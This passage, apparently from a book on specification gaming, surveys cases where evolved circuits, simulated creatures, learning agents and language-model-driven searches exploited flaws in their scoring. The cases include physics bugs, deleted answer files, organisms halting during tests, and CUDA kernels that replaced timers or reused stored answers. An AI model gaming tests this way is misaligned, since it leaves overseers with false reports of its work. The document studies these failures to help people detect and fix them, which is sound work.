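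The true oscillators were also sensitive to the laboratory. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filters. When the researchers reloaded the same configuration, the circuits worked whether the iron was on or off. Unplugging it had apparently sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply that knocked the circuits out of their oscillating state.

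The loading process started the oscillation. If the computer set the same switches in a different order, the circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed a starting condition, such as a charge at a particular point, which only the original order produced. The genotype specified the final position of each switch but not the order, so it did not fully describe a working circuit.

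Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30% in circuits that had come within 1% of the target. Transistors of the same model can differ widely. Layzell notes that the current gain of the common BC109 varies from 200 to 800.

Nobody fully explained how the oscillators kept time. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, whose difference gave a slow beat. Probing showed that a typical circuit on Layzell's board did not work this way. When Layzell simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real ones, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches probably mattered, but although he had made the board easy to probe, he could measure only the ends of the switches and not the circuitry inside them.

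### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell compare the receiver to the evolution of hearing. A bone that supported the gills of fish later propped up the jaw, and later still carried vibrations to the inner ear. No designer chose sound as an input and then fitted a part to receive it. In the same way, they argue, a circuit-board track meant to connect components became an aerial because the result earned a higher score.

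They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor like this. Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958. He was a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Because iron conducts better than the solution, later current tended to follow the threads and maintain them, while unused threads dissolved.

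To train the dish, Pask increased the current whenever it responded as he wished. The extra current allowed more thread to grow, but did not determine where. Pask (1960) explains in *The Natural History of Networks* how this could produce a sensor. Any thread is slightly sensitive to vibration, acidity and other disturbances. If a vibration changes the flow of current in a way that Pask rewards, the region that responded to it grows, and the dish becomes more sensitive to vibration. According to Bird and Layzell, training a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone took about half a day. Pask also grew structures that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

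Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, date the first ear to 1956 or 1957. Their source is Stafford Beer, a fellow cybernetician who worked through the night with Pask and published his account in 2001. The two men lowered a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask watched the dish and announced that it was growing an ear. Beer could not remember exactly how they rewarded it. Bird and Di Paolo say that clear experimental details are lacking and they know of no independent replication.

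Beer's recollection, as Bird and Di Paolo report it, also leaves unclear how the microphone was used. If it fed an electrical signal into the dish, the microphone was the first sensor for sound, and the threads adapted to an input that Pask and Beer had chosen. If it drove a loudspeaker beside the dish, the threads may have responded to the vibration itself. Pask's explanation of how a sensor could grow is clear and plausible, but the historical record is too weak to show that he had ruled out simpler explanations for the ear.

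### Could a simulation have found the aerial?

Bird and Layzell argue that a programmer who simulates an agent must specify how each stimulus affects the agent's sensors, and must leave out most of the environment or the simulation would take too long to run. Evolution can then find good combinations of the available inputs but cannot add a new one. By their definition, a device builds a novel sensor only when the device, not the experimenter, determines which disturbances serve as useful stimuli. They conclude that only physical systems in real environments can do this, and only if their parts have no fixed role and respond to a wide range of influences.

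Bird, Layzell and colleagues take the same distinction from Peter Cariani's classification of adaptive robots. In their own analogy, a conventional learning robot can form new words from a fixed alphabet, while a device that builds a sensor adds a letter to the alphabet. The Khepera, a common research robot, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings. No program can make the robot detect radio waves by combining those readings.

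That is convincing for the Khepera, but a simulation does not have to be built from ready-made sensors. A program could instead calculate the electric and magnetic fields throughout the board and the room. The programmer would supply the laws of physics, the shape of every track and the signals from each computer, without deciding that a track could be an aerial. If the search then connected the right track to the right switch, it would have found the receiver much as it did on the real board. Software can already do part of this calculation. Salon describes engineers who evolved antennas in simulation before building the best designs, including one for a NASA satellite that looked like a bent paper clip. These engineers set out to make antennas, but the simulator still had to calculate how each shape handled radio waves.

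Bird and Layzell could reply that a simulation's author must still think of including the computers. Their own experience supports this. Their simulated NOT gate worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, but they could add that resistor only because they already knew what the oscilloscope was doing. The simulated oscillators failed even though Layzell had included every stray capacitance he expected. These results are a good practical reason to test real hardware, which includes influences nobody has listed, but they don't show that simulation is in principle incapable of producing a novel sensor. The 2002 paper makes both claims, calling such a simulation "practically impossible" in one place and saying in another that only physical systems can "ever" build novel sensors. A year later, Bird, Layzell and colleagues wrote that whether pure computation could do so was undecided and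 controversial.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of a novel sensor. If a sensor is novel only when no experimenter specified the interaction behind it, and everything in a simulation counts as specified, then by definition no simulated sensor can be novel. But the physical board had a designer too. Layzell chose the tracks, the switches and the 1,500 settings that the search could change, and the search found a useful combination of parts that were already there. He did not foresee that combination, but someone who writes a simulation can also fail to foresee what a search will find in it.

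It is also debatable whether the receiver was a sensor in any useful sense. An ear gives an animal information about its surroundings that affects what it does next. Layzell's circuit passed a signal to its output, and it would have scored just as high if it had generated the same signal internally. The circuit had the sensitivity to radio waves that a sensor would need, but the task did not reward it for using them to get information about its surroundings.

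Simulations provide the strongest evidence that people can specify a system's rules without foreseeing everything those rules allow. In some simulated worlds, programmers fixed every rule in advance but did not notice errors in the physics they had written, and evolved creatures surprised them by exploiting those errors to move.

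## Simulated creatures that exploited errors in simulated physics

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines Corporation, reported evolving creatures made of jointed blocks that could swim, walk, jump and follow a light. A genetic algorithm produced both their bodies and their controllers in a simulated three-dimensional world. Some early creatures obeyed the laws of physics but earned high scores by falling over, because the badly chosen score counted the fall as speed. Others drew energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic, a fault in the physics rather than the score.

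### Bodies and brains from one graph

Sims encoded each creature as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, instead of a string. Each node specified the dimensions of a block, the type of joint attaching it to its parent block and the joint's limits. Each arrow specified the position, angle and scale of the next block, and whether to mirror it. To build a creature, the program started at one node and followed the arrows, adding a block for each node it reached. If an arrow led back to its own node, the program repeated the block up to a set limit, so a small graph could describe a long tail or many matching legs.

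Each node also contained a smaller graph for control. Sensors measured joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. Units called neurons combined those signals using sums, products, oscillating waves and other functions. The results set the forces at the joints. Maximum force depended on a block's cross-section while mass depended on its volume, so large creatures were weak for their mass, as large animals are.

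A typical population had 300 creatures. Sims kept the best fifth of each generation and replaced the rest with the survivors' offspring, of which 40% had one parent and 60% had two. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

### Falling instead of walking

Sims scored land creatures by their average ground speed over about ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and that some added a somersault to travel further.

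A rough calculation shows why falling over scored well. When a rigid tower 20 metres tall topples about its base, its centre of mass moves 10 metres sideways, an average of 1 metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller tower moves farther, so selection could raise the score gradually by adding height, whereas a walking creature had to coordinate several joints before it could travel any distance.

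Before the scored part of each test, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall creature could then no longer gain speed by falling over. This fix also affected legitimate designs, because a creature that could walk only from a standing start would first have had to get up.

Peter Krčah, who bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, ran into two loopholes in succession. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still, with its centre of gravity already high. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as well. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large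 blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

Lehman and colleagues do not say how he closed the second loophole, but Sims had already scored creatures by the height of their lowest part, which probably would have closed it. If the program checked which part was lowest at every moment, a somersault would have scored almost nothing, because the head was near the ground while the foot was in the air.

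Scores for movement still have this weakness. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a comparison of reward-design methods that included HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. If the aim was natural movement, the reward did not capture it, even if the simulator calculated the physics correctly.

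### How a time step creates energy

A simulator computes motion in discrete time steps. At each step, it calculates the forces and uses them to estimate positions and velocities a short time later. The simplest rule, Euler's method, treats velocity and force as constant throughout each step.

Take a 1 kg weight on a spring that pulls it back with a force of 1 newton for every metre of stretch. The weight starts at rest, 1 metre from its natural position. Each step multiplies the old velocity by the step length and adds the result to the position, then does the same with the old acceleration and the velocity. With steps of half a second, Euler's method gives these values:

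| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 1.22 |

A real spring without friction would keep its 0.5 joules forever, but the simulated one has more than doubled its energy in two seconds because the rule ignores changes during each step. In the third step, for example, the weight moves from 0.75 to 0.25 metres, but the program applies the stronger pull at 0.75 metres for the whole half second.

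For any spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the spring oscillates (here, 1 radian per second). Over two seconds, the energy grows by 22% with steps of 0.1 seconds, but by only 2% with steps of 0.01 seconds. Faster oscillation makes the error larger. At 0.1 seconds per step, a spring that oscillates ten times as fast doubles its energy in every step.

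Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. Selection for swimming speed then produced creatures that rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Euler's method fails in much the same way for a simple spring as for a creature's more complicated joints whenever forces change quickly compared with the time step.

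In the published system, Sims used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when necessary. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his video of the creatures, Sims mentions outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

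### Thrown into the air by a collision

Simulated collisions can also create energy from nothing. Suppose a 0.1 kg ball hits the ground at 2 metres per second, with 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, and the simulator treats the ground as a stiff spring of 1,000 newtons per metre. A real ball would slow down as it pressed into the ground. But if each simulation step lasts 0.01 seconds, the ball can be just above the surface at one step and 2 cm below it at the next, still moving at full speed. The spring, now compressed by 2 cm, holds another 0.2 joules. Even if the simulator makes no further errors, the ball leaves with twice the energy it brought. With steps a tenth as long, the ball sinks at most 2 mm before the spring starts to slow it, and gains at most 1% more energy.

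Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the time step it needed from the number of cells and used longer steps for smaller robots, so a robot's genotype determined how accurately it was simulated. Selection reduced some robots to only a few cells. Their bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

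Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its blocks together in a certain way. During the development of the video game NERO, evolved robots wiggled straight up walls because of a bug in the commercial game engine Torque.

Errors in modern physics engines can still launch objects. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined tests in which a simulated robot puts a can in a basket. The physics engine PhysX sometimes reported that a can overlapped the basket's thin wall when the two weren't touching. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm, and separating the objects by that distance in a single 4-millisecond step requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second. In one episode, a can drifting at 0.2 metres per second shot off at 22 metres per second. The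 launches usually turned a correct placement into a recorded failure, so they were not exploits. But the error added energy from nowhere, as in Cheney's simulator, and a search that rewarded throwing cans could presumably have learned to use it.

One way to tell a flawed scoring rule from flawed physics is to ask whether the creature would still score well in a perfect simulator. The falling tower would, but the twitching swimmer would not. In practice, researchers can halve the time step and run the test again. If the score drops sharply, it probably depended on numerical error. If it doesn't, it may still depend on an ordinary coding mistake, such as the one in Sims's collision code.

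### What the repairs cost

Shorter time steps reduce numerical error, but halving the step doubles the computing time, which matters in a search that tests hundreds of creatures in every generation. Cheney's team changed how the time step was calculated to reduce sinking. They also increased damping on contact with the ground and raised the minimum size of a robot. Damping takes energy from robots that hop legitimately as well as from those that vibrate, and a minimum size rules out good small designs along with bad ones.

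A ready-made physics engine saves work, but simulated creatures can still exploit its errors. Taylor and Massey used ordinary PCs and ready-made engines to repeat Sims's work, and reported some of the engines' deficiencies in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

Zhou and colleagues tested a limit of 1 metre per second on how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects. The limit made launches much slower, but when they kept it on throughout, one robot policy's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of its 20 original episodes had contained a false launch. They then traced the false overlaps to a threshold in the engine's geometry code and lowered it. The policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. Lowering the threshold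 worked better than limiting the separation speed, but it required a detailed investigation of the engine.

Researchers can also check a simulator for missing or surplus energy without waiting for a creature to exploit it. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a way to recover the formula for a system's energy from its simulated behaviour. In faulty versions of one system, the energy of the upright pose ranged from 21.07 to 63.70; the correct value was 19.60. But the method could not recover the energy at that system's standard time step of 0.2, because the motion was too coarse.

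Any simulator models some features of the world well and others badly. Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at Sussex in the 1990s, recommended adding noise by varying the badly modelled features at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller could not rely on them.

Suppose an exploit of ground contact scores 10 points under one setting of the contact model and nothing under nine others, while an ordinary walker scores 4 points under all ten. The exploit wins 10 to 4 if candidates are tested only under the setting that suits it, but the walker wins by an average of 4 to 1 if they are tested under all ten. Varying the settings this way requires ten tests per candidate instead of one. The designer must also know which features to vary and by how much, because too much noise can make good controllers fail or reward controllers that depend on the noise.

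Thompson's plan to test each circuit on several different chips relied on the same principle, as do more recent robot-training systems that randomise physical properties. One of these systems, DrEureka, generates both the reward and the ranges for these properties. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the generated ranges improved its results on real robots. Noise can't fix a badly chosen score, though, because a tall tower falls over regardless of the ground's friction or stiffness.

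### Hide-and-seek in 2019

Learning agents also exploited simulated physics. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but earned nothing directly for doing so.

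The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter.

This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. If it held the box beneath it, the box moved with it. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because pulling the box forwards pushes the person backwards. The mistake was in the action the researchers had given the agents, not in the time step, so a more accurate engine would have allowed box surfing too. The engine may have calculated the effects of the force correctly.

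The hiders eventually learned to defend against surfing by locking every box before building a shelter, but teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six stages of strategy in the game, but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is stricter, saying that the designers wanted creative strategies a human player might try, not ones that exploited flaws in the physics. It also reports that an earlier bug had let the hiders win every time, and that the agents kept finding other bugs after the researchers fixed it.

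Packt Hub, a technology site, describes three more exploits from the project. Hiders used errors in contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running with it, away from the game. A penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square discouraged agents from leaving but did not fix the errors they could exploit inside it. OpenAI, where the project took place, remarked in its own post that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

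### Learned simulators and levitating solar panels

Some newer simulators contain no hand-written laws of motion. Instead, a neural network learns from recordings to predict a robot's next state, and a policy trains on a simulation built from those predictions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one such system for a four-legged robot. The recording released with it covers 200 seconds of walking and includes no falls. During training, the simulator registers a fall only if another part of the network predicts one, and a network trained only on this recording would have no examples of falls to learn from. A policy that would make the real robot fall could therefore go undetected in the simulator.

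Singh trained policies in learned simulators and tested them in a conventional physics model. Every simulator he trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. He also made 18 adjusted copies of the released simulator. All of them predicted motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A simulator that is accurate on average for recorded walking can still produce a bad policy, because a policy in training can move into states where the predictions are wrong in its favour. The evidence is limited to one robot walking on flat ground, and Singh built the physics model himself and did not test the policies on a real machine.

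A search that uses a language model can exploit simulated physics too. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for arrangements of solar panels. Its first runs found designs that scored extremely high but could not exist. Some had disconnected tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the way the optics simulator divided light or space into discrete pieces. The researchers then repeatedly ran the search, inspected the best designs, and changed the score or the simulator. A human expert and a coding agent called Antigravity looked for violations of physical law, and the agent wrote the patches.

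Repeatedly patching a simulation takes patience as well as computing time. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in which William Punch worked with physicists who supplied the energy model. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

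## Evolved programs that passed their tests without doing the task

Programmers usually judge a program by running it on test cases. Genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, turns the results into a score. People write tests to catch the mistakes that people make, so an evolved program can pass by doing something the tests don't check for. Some evolved programs passed by producing a number too large to store, deleting the correct answers, or crashing their opponents. Systems in which a language model writes the new candidates have produced similar failures, and fixing a test has sometimes taken more work than writing it.

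### A braking force that counted as zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the braking pressure on the drums. Feldt's papers describe the system as installed on a runway, although Lehman and colleagues put it on an aircraft carrier.

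In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the program had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. The force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons (kN), and limits also applied to the pilot's deceleration and the force on the aircraft's hook. A simulator calculated each landing, and the scorer gave penalty points for each failure, so a perfect program scored zero. The penalties were graded. If an aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to another 20% depending on the aircraft's remaining speed, so a program that nearly stopped the aircraft received a smaller penalty than one that hardly braked it.

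Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the genetic algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were applying a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which overflowed and sometimes became zero. When that happened, the simulator registered no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

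Suppose a simulator stores force in units of 10 newtons, using 16 binary digits and no minus sign. It can store any whole number from 0 to 65,535. The next number, 65,536, is a 1 followed by sixteen 0s in binary. The computer keeps only the sixteen 0s, so the stored force rolls over to 0.

| True force | In units of 10 newtons | Stored value | Force used for scoring | Within the 360 kN limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
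| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 kN | Yes |
| 500 kN | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 kN | No |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | 0 kN | Yes |
| 900 kN | 90,000 | 24,464 | 244.64 kN | Yes |
| 1,100 kN | 110,000 | 44,464 | 444.64 kN | No |

Here any force from 655.36 to 1,015.36 kN would pass. Random programs that multiply numbers can easily produce enormous results, which may explain why the exploit appeared so early. A perfect score also required the aircraft to stop in time, so the real overflow presumably corrupted the stress readings but not the simulated motion.

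Lehman and colleagues do not say how Feldt repaired the simulator. One standard remedy is to store any excessive force as the largest possible value, so that it still counts as enormous. This takes almost no extra work. The results Feldt published in 1998 suggest that the loophole was gone. He evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The best program failed 392 landings, and the average was about 1,300 failures.

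During evolution he had tested each candidate on only 25 landings. The 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, took five days. With 10,000 landings per candidate, they would have taken up to 400 times as long, or about five and a half years. The extra landings would still not have exposed the overflow, because they would have used the same simulator.

Feldt wanted to evolve many different programs that could control the brakes by majority vote, so that if one program made a mistake, the others could outvote it. If they all evolved to exploit the same fault in the simulator, the vote could not correct the error. Feldt called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" and considered it crucial that the environment contain no errors.

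Feldt later used evolutionary search to look for faults on purpose. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) examined 400 evolved controllers to see which requirements were hard to meet. None broke the limit on cable force, which suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) describes a tool that searches for tests with unusual results. Feldt demonstrated it on a program for finding the largest item in a list, with a deliberate mistake that made it skip the last item. The tool found a list of two numbers for which the program returned the smaller one. It also found that the program crashed on an empty list, a case the developer in the demonstration had forgotten.

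### Repairs that emptied the output

An empty list also defeated the tests for GenProg, a system that uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. As Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, the user supplies negative tests, which trigger the bug, and positive tests, which cover what the program must still do. A candidate that passes more tests is likely to have more offspring.

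MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. Lehman and colleagues comment that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and few programmers would try to fix a sorting routine by deleting its output.

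For the input 3, 1, 2, a second check would be enough:

| Output | In order? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |

Only the correct output passes both checks. Comparing the lengths of the two lists would have ruled out the empty list but not the last row. With one loophole closed, the search might well have found the other.

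Sorting is unusual because a complete test for it takes only a few lines. For most software, a test that accepted every correct program and no others would be very hard to write. Feldt remarks that there is no reason to use genetic programming if the scorer is harder to build than the program. GenProg's users already had a program that mostly worked, so they could at least compare its old and new behaviour.

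In another GenProg experiment, the correct outputs were stored in text files, and candidates scored better the closer their output came to these files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scorer gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. Missing markers similarly counted as a clean result in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

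The deletion also gave every other candidate the maximum score, so selection could no longer distinguish good repairs from bad ones. In Eurisko, by contrast, H59 had gained points at least partly by standing out from the other rules. Counting a missing file as a failure would have removed the benefit of deleting it. Giving each candidate its own disposable copy of the files would have kept one candidate's deletion from affecting the others, though each test would have taken somewhat longer.

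A third scorer limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to prevent endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them, but it might also have failed good programs when the computer was busy with other work. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all these projects, but they don't say which change fixed which problem.

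### Winning by making the opponent crash

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament between programs that played a form of tic-tac-toe requiring five marks in a row on an infinitely large board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used a neural network evolved with a method that researchers had earlier applied to Othello.

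The network received the state of the board and produced the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function to allow a wide range of coordinates. Raising a unit's input from 5 to 14 increases its output from about 148 to about 1.2 million, so small changes to the network could send a move very far away.

Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a program stored every square in a rectangle, a move a million rows and a million columns away would require a trillion squares, or a terabyte of memory at one byte each, while a program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed one more entry.

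Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but every square exists on an infinite board, so the moves appear to have been legal. The opponents had a real bug, and a programmer could reasonably call their losses fair. But the strategy was worthless for playing tic-tac-toe, because it would have lost to any opponent that kept running.

There is no record of a fix. The organisers could have required each move to be within, say, 100 squares of an existing mark, which would have ruled out few useful moves in a game about making short rows. Treating a crash as a void game would have removed the incentive to cause one, but a losing program could then have crashed to avoid defeat.

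### Organisms that replicated less under test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, software in which small programs called digital organisms copy themselves and compete for space and computing time. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so there is no separate score. An organism also runs faster, and so copies itself faster, if it performs tasks with the numbers it receives as input.

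Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations while keeping their copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It eliminated any mutant that copied faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the screen because they appeared not to replicate at all, then copied themselves quickly once they were back among the varied inputs of the main population. The screen removed fast mutants that copied themselves normally during the test and kept any that happened to halt.

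He first tried to fix this by giving the test environment random inputs drawn from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test.

The figures below are invented, and assume that performing a task doubles an organism's speed.

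| Chance of performing the task | Chance of passing one test | Average speed afterwards, compared with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.9 |

Since only a mutation triggered the test, exact copies of a mutant that passed would not have to take it again. If ordinary organisms double in number every hour and nothing limits their growth, one organism has 1,024 descendants after ten hours. An organism that copies itself 1.5 times as fast has 32,768. A lineage with this advantage can lose half its mutants to the test and still end up well ahead.

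Testing each mutant five times would lower the pass rate in the third row from 50% to about 3%. But a mutant that performed the task 10% of the time would still pass all five tests 59% of the time, so speeds could keep rising in smaller steps. The screen would also take five times as long.

Ofria's second repair worked. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape elimination by slowing down for a test, because he was measuring the same copying that gave them their advantage. The drawback was that the system had to keep records on every lineage throughout the run instead of testing each mutant briefly.

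Randomizing the inputs can fully fix a test when its only flaw is a predictable pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Lehman and colleagues report that presenting the objects in random order easily solved the problem. Random inputs also removed the pattern in Avida, but organisms there still gained from behaving differently during the test than afterwards.

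### The AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses a language model to evolve faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia graphics processors. A kernel scored well if it gave the same output as a reference program and took less time. Some of the speed-ups Sakana AI first reported depended on faults in the evaluation.

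The tasks came from KernelBench, a collection of reference programs written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a different kernel-writing system, identifies a fault in KernelBench's evaluation code. The code ran the candidate kernel immediately after the reference program, and the candidate could receive a block of memory that still held the reference program's correct output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could leave the rest of that memory untouched and pass.

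If a kernel calculates only the first 1,000 of 4,000 output numbers, it does a quarter of the work and may finish up to four times as fast. The other 3,000 numbers are still correct because the reference program put them there. *Kevin* reports fixing this by running the candidate before the reference, which takes no extra computing. The same fault probably produced some of Sakana AI's inflated results.

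A kernel could also give correct answers for the tested inputs, such as the table sizes used in the benchmark, but wrong ones for other sizes it was supposed to handle. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises a later paper in which Lange and colleagues, who developed the AI CUDA Engineer, examined such failures. When they excluded tasks they considered contaminated, the overall speed-up on 200 tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, so the gain over the reference shrank by more than three-quarters, from 213% to 49%.

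Other researchers had to re-examine Sakana AI's public collection of kernels before they could use it for comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of the collection on 59 problems. For each problem, the reviewers started with the fastest kernel listed as correct and moved on to the next fastest if it appeared to game the test or only called existing PyTorch functions. They continued until they accepted a kernel or ran out. They judged the kernels by reading the code and did not run them.

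Stricter benchmarks check programs as they run and also inspect their code. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) did both for kernels written by language-model agents, using a language model to inspect the code. These checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | How it improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculated with 16-bit numbers and converted the answer to 32 bits |
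| Altered timer | 134 | Replaced the function that reports elapsed time |
| Hidden work | 100 | Put work in a queue that the timer did not measure |
| Stored answers | 67 | Saved correct results during the correctness check and reused them while being timed |
| Other | 29 | Various |

The largest category, the use of 16-bit arithmetic, is also the most debatable. Many applications can tolerate it, and an engineer might choose it for the same reason, whereas replacing the timer cannot be defended this way. Using 16-bit arithmetic counts as an exploit here because the task called for 32-bit arithmetic and the correctness check was too loose to detect the difference.

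Some of these loopholes are easy to close. *CUDA-L1* (2025), whose kernels came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning, recommends waiting for every queue to finish before stopping the timer. Having a language model inspect each submission takes more computation, and the model can reject legitimate code or miss a new trick. The 14.5% figure includes only the cases that the checks caught.

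### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

In mathematics, a candidate either satisfies the conditions of a problem or does not, so this kind of search might seem safer there. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. A language model rewrites the better-scoring programs in a population, and a verifier, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores the result. In most cases, each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could.

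AlphaEvolve's results were mostly sound. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. But Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some flaws came from unreliable answers by cheap language models. Others came from verifiers that checked only a limited number of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere.

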